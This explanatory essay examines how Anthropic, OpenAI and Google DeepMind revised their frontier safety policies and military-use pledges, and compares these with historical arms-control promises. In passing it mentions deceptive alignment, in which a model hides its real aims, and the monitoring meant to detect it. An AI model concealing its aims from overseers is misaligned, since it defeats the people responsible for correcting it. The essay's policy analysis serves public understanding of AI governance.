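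Contracts made it harder to end a pledge quietly. Google could delete its list with a blog post, but the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to give up its restrictions, and the dispute became public when Anthropic refused. However, a contract term is only useful if someone can tell when the customer breaks it. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms, so it had to take the department's word that nobody was using Claude for the two forbidden purposes. OpenAI may be able to see more, but its clause gives it fewer grounds to object, and the only remedy it mentions is ending the contract.

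The courts have not enforced any company's pledge. Neither ruling decided whether Claude may direct a weapon, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Even if Anthropic won completely, that would not restore its two restrictions to a military contract.

The courts can change how much a lab loses by refusing a military use. Anthropic told Lin that the sanctions she had suspended would, if they took effect, cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The publicity has also helped the company. The appeals court's April order, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), quotes Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as heroes and that they were "#2 in the App store now". A lab with fewer private customers would gain less from such publicity and might not survive the designation.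 If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the 2018 law would no longer let the secretary treat a lab's open refusal itself as a security threat, though the lab would still risk losing its Pentagon contracts.

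## How AI labs have revised their own safety policies

An AI lab writes its own frontier safety policy, tests its own models against it and can amend it alone, and its customers have no say. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times, Google DeepMind three times and OpenAI once, with another rewrite under way in August 2026.

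### How such a policy works

Anthropic applied its policy before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The capability threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tested the model and could not rule out that it had crossed this threshold, so the policy required safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included filters against dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the safeguards were good enough, and the company released the model.

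That case was easy because the safeguards were ready. The policy matters most when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards exist. The lab must then stop, go ahead without them, or change the policy.

The table follows three clauses through every published version. "Same" means no significant change to that clause.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Threshold for automating AI research | Who decides | Change |
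|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | None | Scaling officer, with tests the board approves | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause, or use equivalent interim measures | AI replaces an entry-level researcher, or speeds up progress dramatically | Chief executive and scaling officer | Tightening (threshold), loosening (tests) |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | Splits these into two levels | Same | Tightening |
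| 2.2, May 2025 | Same, but ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Same | Same | Loosening |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two scenarios about rivals | AI packs two years of progress into one | Board and trust must also approve if rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed | Loosening (first two), tightening (third) |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same | Doubling refers to progress, not researchers' productivity | Same | Reinterpretation, written into the text |
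| 3.2, April 2026 | Same | Same | Trust can order outside reviews | Tightening |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Same | Same | Same | None here |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same | Progress must also be double its fastest past rate | Same | Loosening |
| **OpenAI** Beta, December 2023 | No release above "medium" remaining risk, no development above "high" | AI does research fully autonomously | Leadership, with an advisory group; board can overrule | |
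| 2, April 2025 | "High" models need safeguards before release, "critical" ones during development too | Separate levels for assisting and automating research | Much the same | Loosening (rival clause), tightening (threshold) |
| **DeepMind** 1.0, May 2024 | Hold the model back, or add protocols | AI greatly speeds up research, or automates it | No named body | |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The response "may" include a hold | Much the same | Internal councils | Loosening (first), tightening (third) |
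| 3.0, September 2025 | Large internal uses may need a safety case too | Much the same | Much the same | Tightening |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Higher security bar against misuse | Joins the section on misaligned AI | Adds a short governance section | Tightening |

The clause on missing safeguards is the most important of the three, and it changed most at Anthropic.

### How Anthropic reversed its default

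Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic no longer makes that promise. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest demands are now among the industry recommendations. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

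Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. The policy does not require a delay if competitors are close and even one of them lacks strong safety measures.

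Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy also made exceptions because of rivals. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. From version 2.0, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But restraint was still the default, and Anthropic needed a reason to depart from it. Under version 3, Anthropic continues development by default and has to wait only if it finds good evidence about its competitors, which it concedes in an appendix is hard to get.

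Anthropic says it gave up the promise because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on leading models. This is a serious argument, and governments make much the same one in Geneva about rules their enemies won't follow. However, Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation, although it could have relied on the footnote until a rival actually behaved that way.

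*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow in practice. It warns that other labs may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting the new parts. These require Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public roadmap of safety goals. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve. These rules make a decision to go ahead more visible but don't prevent it.

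Anthropic also concluded that some of its early rules were poor guesses. Version 1.0 of its policy would have required stronger safeguards for models with a fairly basic ability to copy themselves and survive on their own. By version 2.0, the company had decided that this ability did not call for ASL-3 safeguards and made it a trigger for further tests instead. Anthropic had also promised to test models every three months, and admits that it finished one round three days late. In version 2.0 it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Both changes seem sensible, although the second relaxed a deadline the company had just missed.

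### The threshold for automating AI research

The threshold for AI that automates AI research has changed most often, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to define. The worry is that a model able to do the lab's research will bring every other danger sooner. From October 2024, one trigger was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this level, but that confidently ruling out that a model had done so was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced the level with a much higher one. The new level is reached when a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation.

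The old level would have required Anthropic to write up the main risks from models with goals of their own. That level is gone, but the requirement partly remains because Anthropic's regular Risk Reports now cover the subject. There is no longer a warning level between ordinary progress and a doubling, and Anthropic suggests that adding one may be sensible.

"Doubling" the pace of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. If a lab's effective computing power (bigger computers combined with better algorithms) normally grows by a factor of *b* in a year, a doubled pace means it grows by *b*². In Anthropic's example, hardware and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain, so *b* is 9 and a doubled pace means growth by a factor of about 81 in one year. This is much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort rarely produces twice the progress.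 Version 3.0 could have meant either kind of doubling, and version 3.1 specified doubled progress, which is harder to reach.

Version 3.4 also addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would cut yearly progress to a factor of 3, but AI researchers bring it back up to 9. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since 3² is 9. Under version 3.4 this does not meet the threshold, because total progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue without accelerating, and that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. This is a fair account of the threshold's purpose, but it also means that a lab could depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing it.

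Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had on July 15 and found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

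Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of progress would have required security strong enough to keep states from stealing the model's weights. Version 3.4 recommends roughly that standard of security for the industry. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold includes ambitious research projects on security, extensive logging of its AI development, alignment tests (checks that a model behaves as its makers intend) and outside review.

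### OpenAI's levels of risk

OpenAI's first framework, summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, limited both the release and development of models according to their risk. Fortune (2025) reported the 2025 revision as a clear retreat. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but it would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards.

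The change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was smaller than it appears. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon if safeguards lowered its score from "high" to "medium". The new version applies the label "high" to the model's ability and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, praises the clearer structure and the attention to models that OpenAI uses internally. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work.

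The clause about rivals more clearly loosens the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but this requires little if the rival has almost none.

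OpenAI and Anthropic now allow different exceptions to their safety rules. OpenAI can relax its rule only after a competitor has acted badly, which was also Anthropic's policy before version 3. On paper, OpenAI's policy is now the stricter of the two, although OpenAI can use its exception without its board's approval.

The 2025 version is also more precise about automated research. AI reaches OpenAI's "high" level when it helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. One way it can reach "critical" is by enabling a new generation of models to be developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for months. A lab that doubled its pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of this fivefold speedup.

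In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it expected safety to depend increasingly on real-world safeguards, so it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer requirements. It therefore removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through terms of service and monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to the whole approach because it covers only dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. OpenAI has since set risk levels for "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to explain its compliance with new laws.

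### Google DeepMind's softer verb

Google DeepMind's framework never had as firm a rule as Anthropic's. In the first version, the company said it would put development or deployment on hold if a model approached a critical capability before the safeguards were ready, or would add protocols to prevent this. In version 2.0, it said only that its response "may" involve a hold. DeepMind also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it might adopt only if others did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and attracted far more attention, probably because it had promised more.

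Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on February 4, 2025, the day Google deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue. That version set out ways to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Version 3.0 extended safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough, to cover some large internal uses as well as public releases. This tightened the policy, because a model that automates research may do most of its work before any customer sees it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced version 3.0, described their approach as evidence-based.

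*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the April 2026 version an improvement, mainly for its new capability levels and stronger security. It finds the new governance section thin and notes that DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The same is broadly true of all three labs. Apart from the role of Anthropic's trust, no version of their policies gives anyone outside the company's management and board a say in whether a model goes ahead.

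### Edits made just before a release

Several of these changes came when a lab was about to need them:

- OpenAI published version 2 on April 15, 2025, and released its o3 model the next day.
- Anthropic published version 2.2 on May 14, 2025, and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later.
- Anthropic dropped its entry-level research threshold two weeks after saying that it could barely rule it out.
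- OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its Astra model neared the "critical" level for hacking.

Before version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the only insiders that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. This made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, but nothing in it was new when Anthropic changed the standard.

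In March, Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It made the change in version 2.1 of its policy, on the grounds that the commitment added needless complexity. About seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4 became the first model under ASL-3.

Timing alone doesn't prove a bad motive. Staff look hardest at a rule when they are about to apply it, so honest corrections would also cluster before releases. Anthropic narrowed the research threshold in July 2026 but still declared four months later that it had met the threshold, which is unlikely if the company had narrowed it to avoid that result. A better sign of trouble is an edit that makes the pending release easier and rests on an argument the lab could have made a year before, as in version 2.2.

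The Astra case is harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing overhead, which suggests that the rewrite was not simply a relaxation. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model the company's first at the "critical" level and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards. The 2023 text would have allowed this only if those safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to "medium".

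### The White House and Seoul commitments

The labs have also made promises to governments, which they can't revise on their own. In July 2023 seven companies, including all three labs or their parents, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on testing, security and labelling AI content. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

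Those zeros may exaggerate the problem, because the study could count only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. But if outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping its promise, the promise gives them little reassurance, even if the company is keeping it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety policies. By METR's count, twelve developers had published one by the time Anthropic was on version 2.2 of its own. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos et al., 2025) graded twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They rate the documents by those industries' standards and don't measure whether a lab follows its policy or how careful it is in practice.

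Stelling and colleagues graded whether a policy provides for pausing development, and they count the lack of thresholds for a pause among the most serious gaps. But neither study examined whether companies hold back when their policies call for it. In Seoul the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise has come under the most strain since. The third version of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the policy lets the company continue in a close race when it cannot show that the risk is contained. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text leaves each company to set its own thresholds. If so, a signatory can change what the promise requires of it by rewriting its own policy.

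### The pause that no policy required

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that preventing risks was no longer enough and that labs had to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he announced what Anthropic would do on its own.

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). More than 100 technical employees moved from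 work on capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

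Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy required none of it. The policy requires the company to delay when it is clearly ahead or when all its competitors are careful, and Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company remains free to pause in other circumstances, as version 3.1 had stated explicitly.

### How much time the pause buys

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas on small models for six weeks, so the large run starts with better methods. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this will recover "some (but far from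 all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Lifland and Amodei can both be right, because Amodei is describing when Anthropic's next model will arrive, while Lifland is describing when a capability will.

The 14-day wait sounds smaller but would probably do more, because it applies to every new frontier model:

| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
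|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks, for fully automated AI research |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 4 weeks, for AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days, for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days, for superintelligence |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement between the estimates is not independent confirmation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reached 84 days by multiplying 14 days by six generations of models. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure because it assumes that progress stops during each wait, whereas in practice researchers carry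 on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate, and thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Lifland is less critical and values the practice that labs would get in using waiting periods, but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to make room for a deal with China. These critics reject both the length of the delay and version 3's premise that a lab pausing alone would simply give the lead to less careful ones. That premise would be wrong if a lone pause could persuade other labs or governments to slow down.

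The delay also may not have been a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors evidently did not see the announcement as a disaster, although the essay contained other news. The transfer of 100 people is better evidence of a sacrifice, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have left them where they were.

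OpenAI answered on the same day with a proposal for all labs. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits would rise as safeguards improve. Labs would judge where they stand partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

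OpenAI did not specify the first limit or what a lab must do to pass the check, so the proposal is still a plan for making a rule. It addresses the problem that both companies cite, since a lab that stops at a shared limit doesn't lose ground to others that stop there too. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this had set it back against competitors.

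### Whether discretion is weaker than a rule

In November 2026, Amodei used his discretion to delay a training run that the policy in force, version 3.4, would have allowed him to start. Discretion also let him choose measures suited to the moment, such as moving staff, that nobody would have thought to write into a policy in 2023.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic had since given up, the acceleration it reported on November 10 would probably have required the company to secure its model weights against states before training anything stronger. The six-week delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the next model. Amodei therefore chose to do, for a period he set himself, part of what the old policy would have required until the work was finished. Anthropic might not have kept the old policy in place, however, because a lab that can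 amend its own rules always has discretion. If the company had been unwilling to stop in November, it could have rewritten version 2.2 in October.

A written policy mostly makes a lab's commitments harder to change. Anthropic's board has to approve a change in consultation with the trust, and the company has to publish the new text and record the differences, which is how outsiders know about the insider exemption and the removal of the research threshold. Anthropic also credits its policy with making staff finish safeguards on time, and the preparation for Claude Opus 4 supports this claim. A deadline can have that effect even when everyone knows that management could move it.

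The 14-day wait is somewhere between the two. It has a fixed length, a trigger and a forbidden use, so it is more precise than most of version 3.4. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and because the wait is an experiment outside the policy, Amodei could presumably end it without a board vote.

Leaving the decision to a lab's leaders is probably a weaker safeguard when they want to go ahead, which is when it matters most. Anthropic's leaders wanted to slow down in November, so almost any arrangement would have worked. January will be a somewhat harder test, because the company will have a model waiting and competitors at most a few months away. Outsiders will be able to judge the decision to resume only if Anthropic publishes the security and alignment standard it was waiting to meet.

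## Why some promises of restraint held and others did not

Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it likes, so whether the wait lasts will depend partly on what the company would gain and lose by dropping it. Governments and armed forces face the same comparison. Call the gain from breaking a promise G, the chance that others catch and penalise the breach p, and the loss if they do L. An institution that cares about nothing else has reason to keep its promise as long as

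p × L ≥ G

Suppose a state has promised not to field drones that attack without a person's approval. If it breaks the promise, there is a 50% chance of sanctions that would cost it 100, so its expected loss is 50. The drones would be worth 30 to it, so it keeps the promise. Then a rival fields faster drones, and matching them becomes worth 60. The state now breaks the promise, even though the terms are the same. If inspectors raise the chance of sanctions to 70%, the expected loss rises to 70 and the state keeps the promise again.

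Inspection can raise p only so far, because p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach multiplied by the chance that they then act on it. If those chances are 90% and 10%, p is 0.09, and perfect inspection would raise it only to 0.1. States can also lawfully withdraw from many promises. If a state would lose 40 by withdrawing openly, it won't cheat when p is 0.7, but it will withdraw, because the loss is smaller than the 60 it would gain.

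The model omits a good deal. Officers may believe in a rule, or follow it out of habit without considering a breach. Governments are also made up of people with different concerns, and a minister may fear voters more than foreign sanctions. Counting guilt and lost votes as part of L would let the formula fit any outcome after the fact. The model is most useful for asking which of the three quantities changed.

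### How legally binding a rule is

Lawyers would look first at the rule itself. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) assess international rules on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds its parties, precision is how clearly it specifies what they must do, and delegation is how much authority they give third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding.

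Precision matters more when delegation is low, because without a court, governments themselves usually interpret the vague rules meant to restrain them. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has this problem. But a precise rule is not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. A "drive slowly" sign may slow them down, but a 55 mile per hour limit won't.

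Compliance was deliberately left out of the definition of legalisation so that researchers could test whether governments are better at keeping promises that are more legalised. Three weapons treaties that often come up in debates about autonomous weapons allow a rough test.

| Rule | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1936 | High | High | Low | The United States broke them on its first day at war |
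| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | High | High | Low | Largely held |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | High | High | Low | Five European states left in 2025 and 2026 |

The three rules score about the same and had very different fates, so something else must explain the difference.

### The submarine rules of 1936

Before sinking an enemy merchant ship, a surface warship traditionally had to stop it, search it and look after the people on board. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this rule to submarines. When most of that treaty was about to expire, governments copied the rule into a separate document. The document has no time limit and 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936).

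The text, which lagen.nu also reproduces, barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship until it had "placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was close by.

The number of states that join an agreement is a poor measure of how much they give up. The UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, all landlocked, among the states that joined in 1937.

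Naval officers doubted the rule from the start. A 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute argued that even a submarine that managed to stop and search a merchant ship could not legally sink it, because it would have nowhere safe to put the passengers and crew. Merchant ships could also carry guns, and one gun is far more dangerous to a surfaced submarine than to a cruiser. Hyman Rickover, later the admiral in charge of the U.S. Navy's nuclear submarines, predicted in 1935 that navies would ignore the treaty because it protected armed and unarmed merchant ships alike.

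Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan* (2009) traces how the US Navy made plans well before the war to abandon the rule. HistoryNet's review of the book summarises the steps. In December 1940 a war plan let fleet commanders declare zones where they could bar merchant ships or capture any that entered. In February 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, told the commander in Asia that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those zones. This reinterpreted civilian ships as military ones without changing the treaty. By September, Stark and his chief planner had decided to drop the limits as soon as war began, without waiting for a Japanese violation to justify it.

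Stark sent the order at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on December 7, 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. Japan started the war with 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping. By the end of the war, American submarines had sunk 1,113 merchant ships, totalling 4.8 million tons.

Historians disagree about why the rule restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships failed. The usual explanation is that submarines could not obey it, but Holwitt describes a prewar American doctrine that largely did. It told submarines to spare merchant ships sailing alone and to attack without warning only troopships, ships in convoy and clearly armed ships. Japan did not organise regular convoys until March 1944, so following this doctrine would have let most of its cargo through. Holwitt concludes that the United States abandoned the rule out of strategic need. The badly written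 treaty made that decision easier.

In the terms of the model, G was very large and p was close to zero. Everyone could see the sinkings, but nobody was in a position to punish them. The country most likely to object was the United States, which had gone to war with Germany in 1917 over the same practice but was now doing it too. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the 1936 rules. It said that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship pass "harmless before his periscope". But according to the judgment, excerpted by the history site PHDN, the judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on these breaches, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States had done the same in the Pacific from its first day at war.

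It is less clear who made the American decision. Holwitt finds no document showing that Stark consulted President Roosevelt or the navy secretary, and concludes that officers bypassed their civilian superiors. HistoryNet acknowledges the lack of documents but argues that Roosevelt probably knew something of so large a change, since he followed small details of naval business. If Holwitt is right, a promise by the country's political leaders lasted only until the officers who had to carry it out thought it too burdensome.

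The Navy never amended its own rules. Its instructions on the law of naval warfare, reissued in April 1944, still told submariners to obey the 1930 treaty. Since the instructions were useless as a guide, captains had to set their own limits. After sinking three fishing boats in three days with no survivors, Slade Cutter asked his admiral what to do about such boats. The admiral told him to "let your conscience be your guide". Cutter stopped attacking them, but other captains continued. In January 1943 Dudley Morton had his crew fire on the survivors of a sunken transport, many of whom turned out to be Indian prisoners of war. Holwitt regards this as a direct consequence of dropping the old rule without setting a new one.

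### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol that forbids them to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. The protocol defines blindness partly as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. It does not cover accidental blinding by other military lasers.

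Armed forces faced some pressure to build blinding lasers. About thirty had taken an interest in military lasers, which strike at the speed of light and need no ammunition. During the negotiations, a Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could injure eyes, so the protocol, unlike China's later proposal on autonomous weapons, banned a kind of weapon that already existed. The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted its own policy against using such lasers and became one of the protocol's main supporters.

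The ban on blinding lasers has largely held, in that they have not become a normal weapon of war. But nobody inspects for them, and armed forces are still allowed to own lasers that temporarily dazzle people or destroy sensors, so a violation could be hard to tell apart from an accident with a legal laser.

Campaigners attribute the success of the ban on blinding laser weapons to horror at the injury. Blindness is easy to imagine, doctors could describe it, and the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 that persuaded many governments. The other explanation is that the ban held because armed forces had little use for the weapon. They had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier, and the protocol still allowed the lasers they valued most, which were used to measure range, guide bombs and disable sensors. France and Germany had wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare,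 whatever the device, but the United States and Britain insisted on the narrower ban and got it.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but the bargaining suggests that usefulness determined what governments would give up. They were horrified enough to abandon a weapon they hardly needed, but not to accept a rule that might interfere with their rangefinders.

### The landmine treaty and its exit clause

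The 1997 landmine treaty bans its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Its supporters negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions required consensus and states had agreed only to restrict mines rather than ban them. China, India and Russia stayed out of the negotiations, and the United States took part but never joined the treaty.

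Under Article 20, a party can leave six months after giving notice and explaining its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it must wait until the conflict is over. Abbott and colleagues point out that most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The original drafters meant this wording to constrain governments, which might otherwise have claimed the right to leave for any reason.

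For more than two decades, the treaty worked well. Trade in the mines almost stopped, and even some countries outside the treaty changed their behaviour. Finland, which had long considered them important for defending its border with Russia, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and the last of their withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Ukraine could not leave while it was at war, so it declared that it was suspending the treaty, which contains no provision for suspension.

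The five governments said that the threat from Russia had changed and that their forces needed every option. Campaigners replied that mines mostly hurt civilians and do little to decide wars, as studies in the 1990s had found. Some also see a wider retreat. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) is a guide for campaigners on defending such treaties in "challenging times".

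The threat must explain much of why the five countries left, because all of them border Russia and they left within about three years of the invasion. But Norway also borders Russia, and it decided to stay. It had helped lead the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, so its politicians probably had more to lose at home by leaving. One can't predict this difference from the model without already knowing each country's politics.

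The exit clause gave the five governments a respectable way to drop their promise, which presumably made leaving easier. But it also meant that they left in public, gave reasons and six months' notice, and remained bound in the meantime. By contrast, the submarine rules had no time limit, and the United States planned its breach in secret. Even after leaving the treaty, a country that has destroyed its mines must buy or make new ones before it can use any.

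### Whether these cases fit autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, presents the ban on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. The laser ban shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before it spreads, and can do so by consensus within the CCW.

The comparison has serious weaknesses, and the most important is that autonomy is more useful than blinding lasers, which only blinded people. Autonomy lets a weapon keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, react faster than a person and operate without a large crew. In this respect it looks much more like the submarine, and militaries will probably gain the most from breaking a promise to restrict it in wartime.

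Autonomous weapons also have no characteristic injury. Mines take off legs and lasers destroy retinas, so campaigners against those weapons could show people the victims. Someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a remotely piloted one. Campaigners have often argued that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, but this argument gets weaker as the machines improve, much like Anthropic's objection that Claude was not yet reliable enough. The objection that killing by machine violates human dignity would not weaken in this way.

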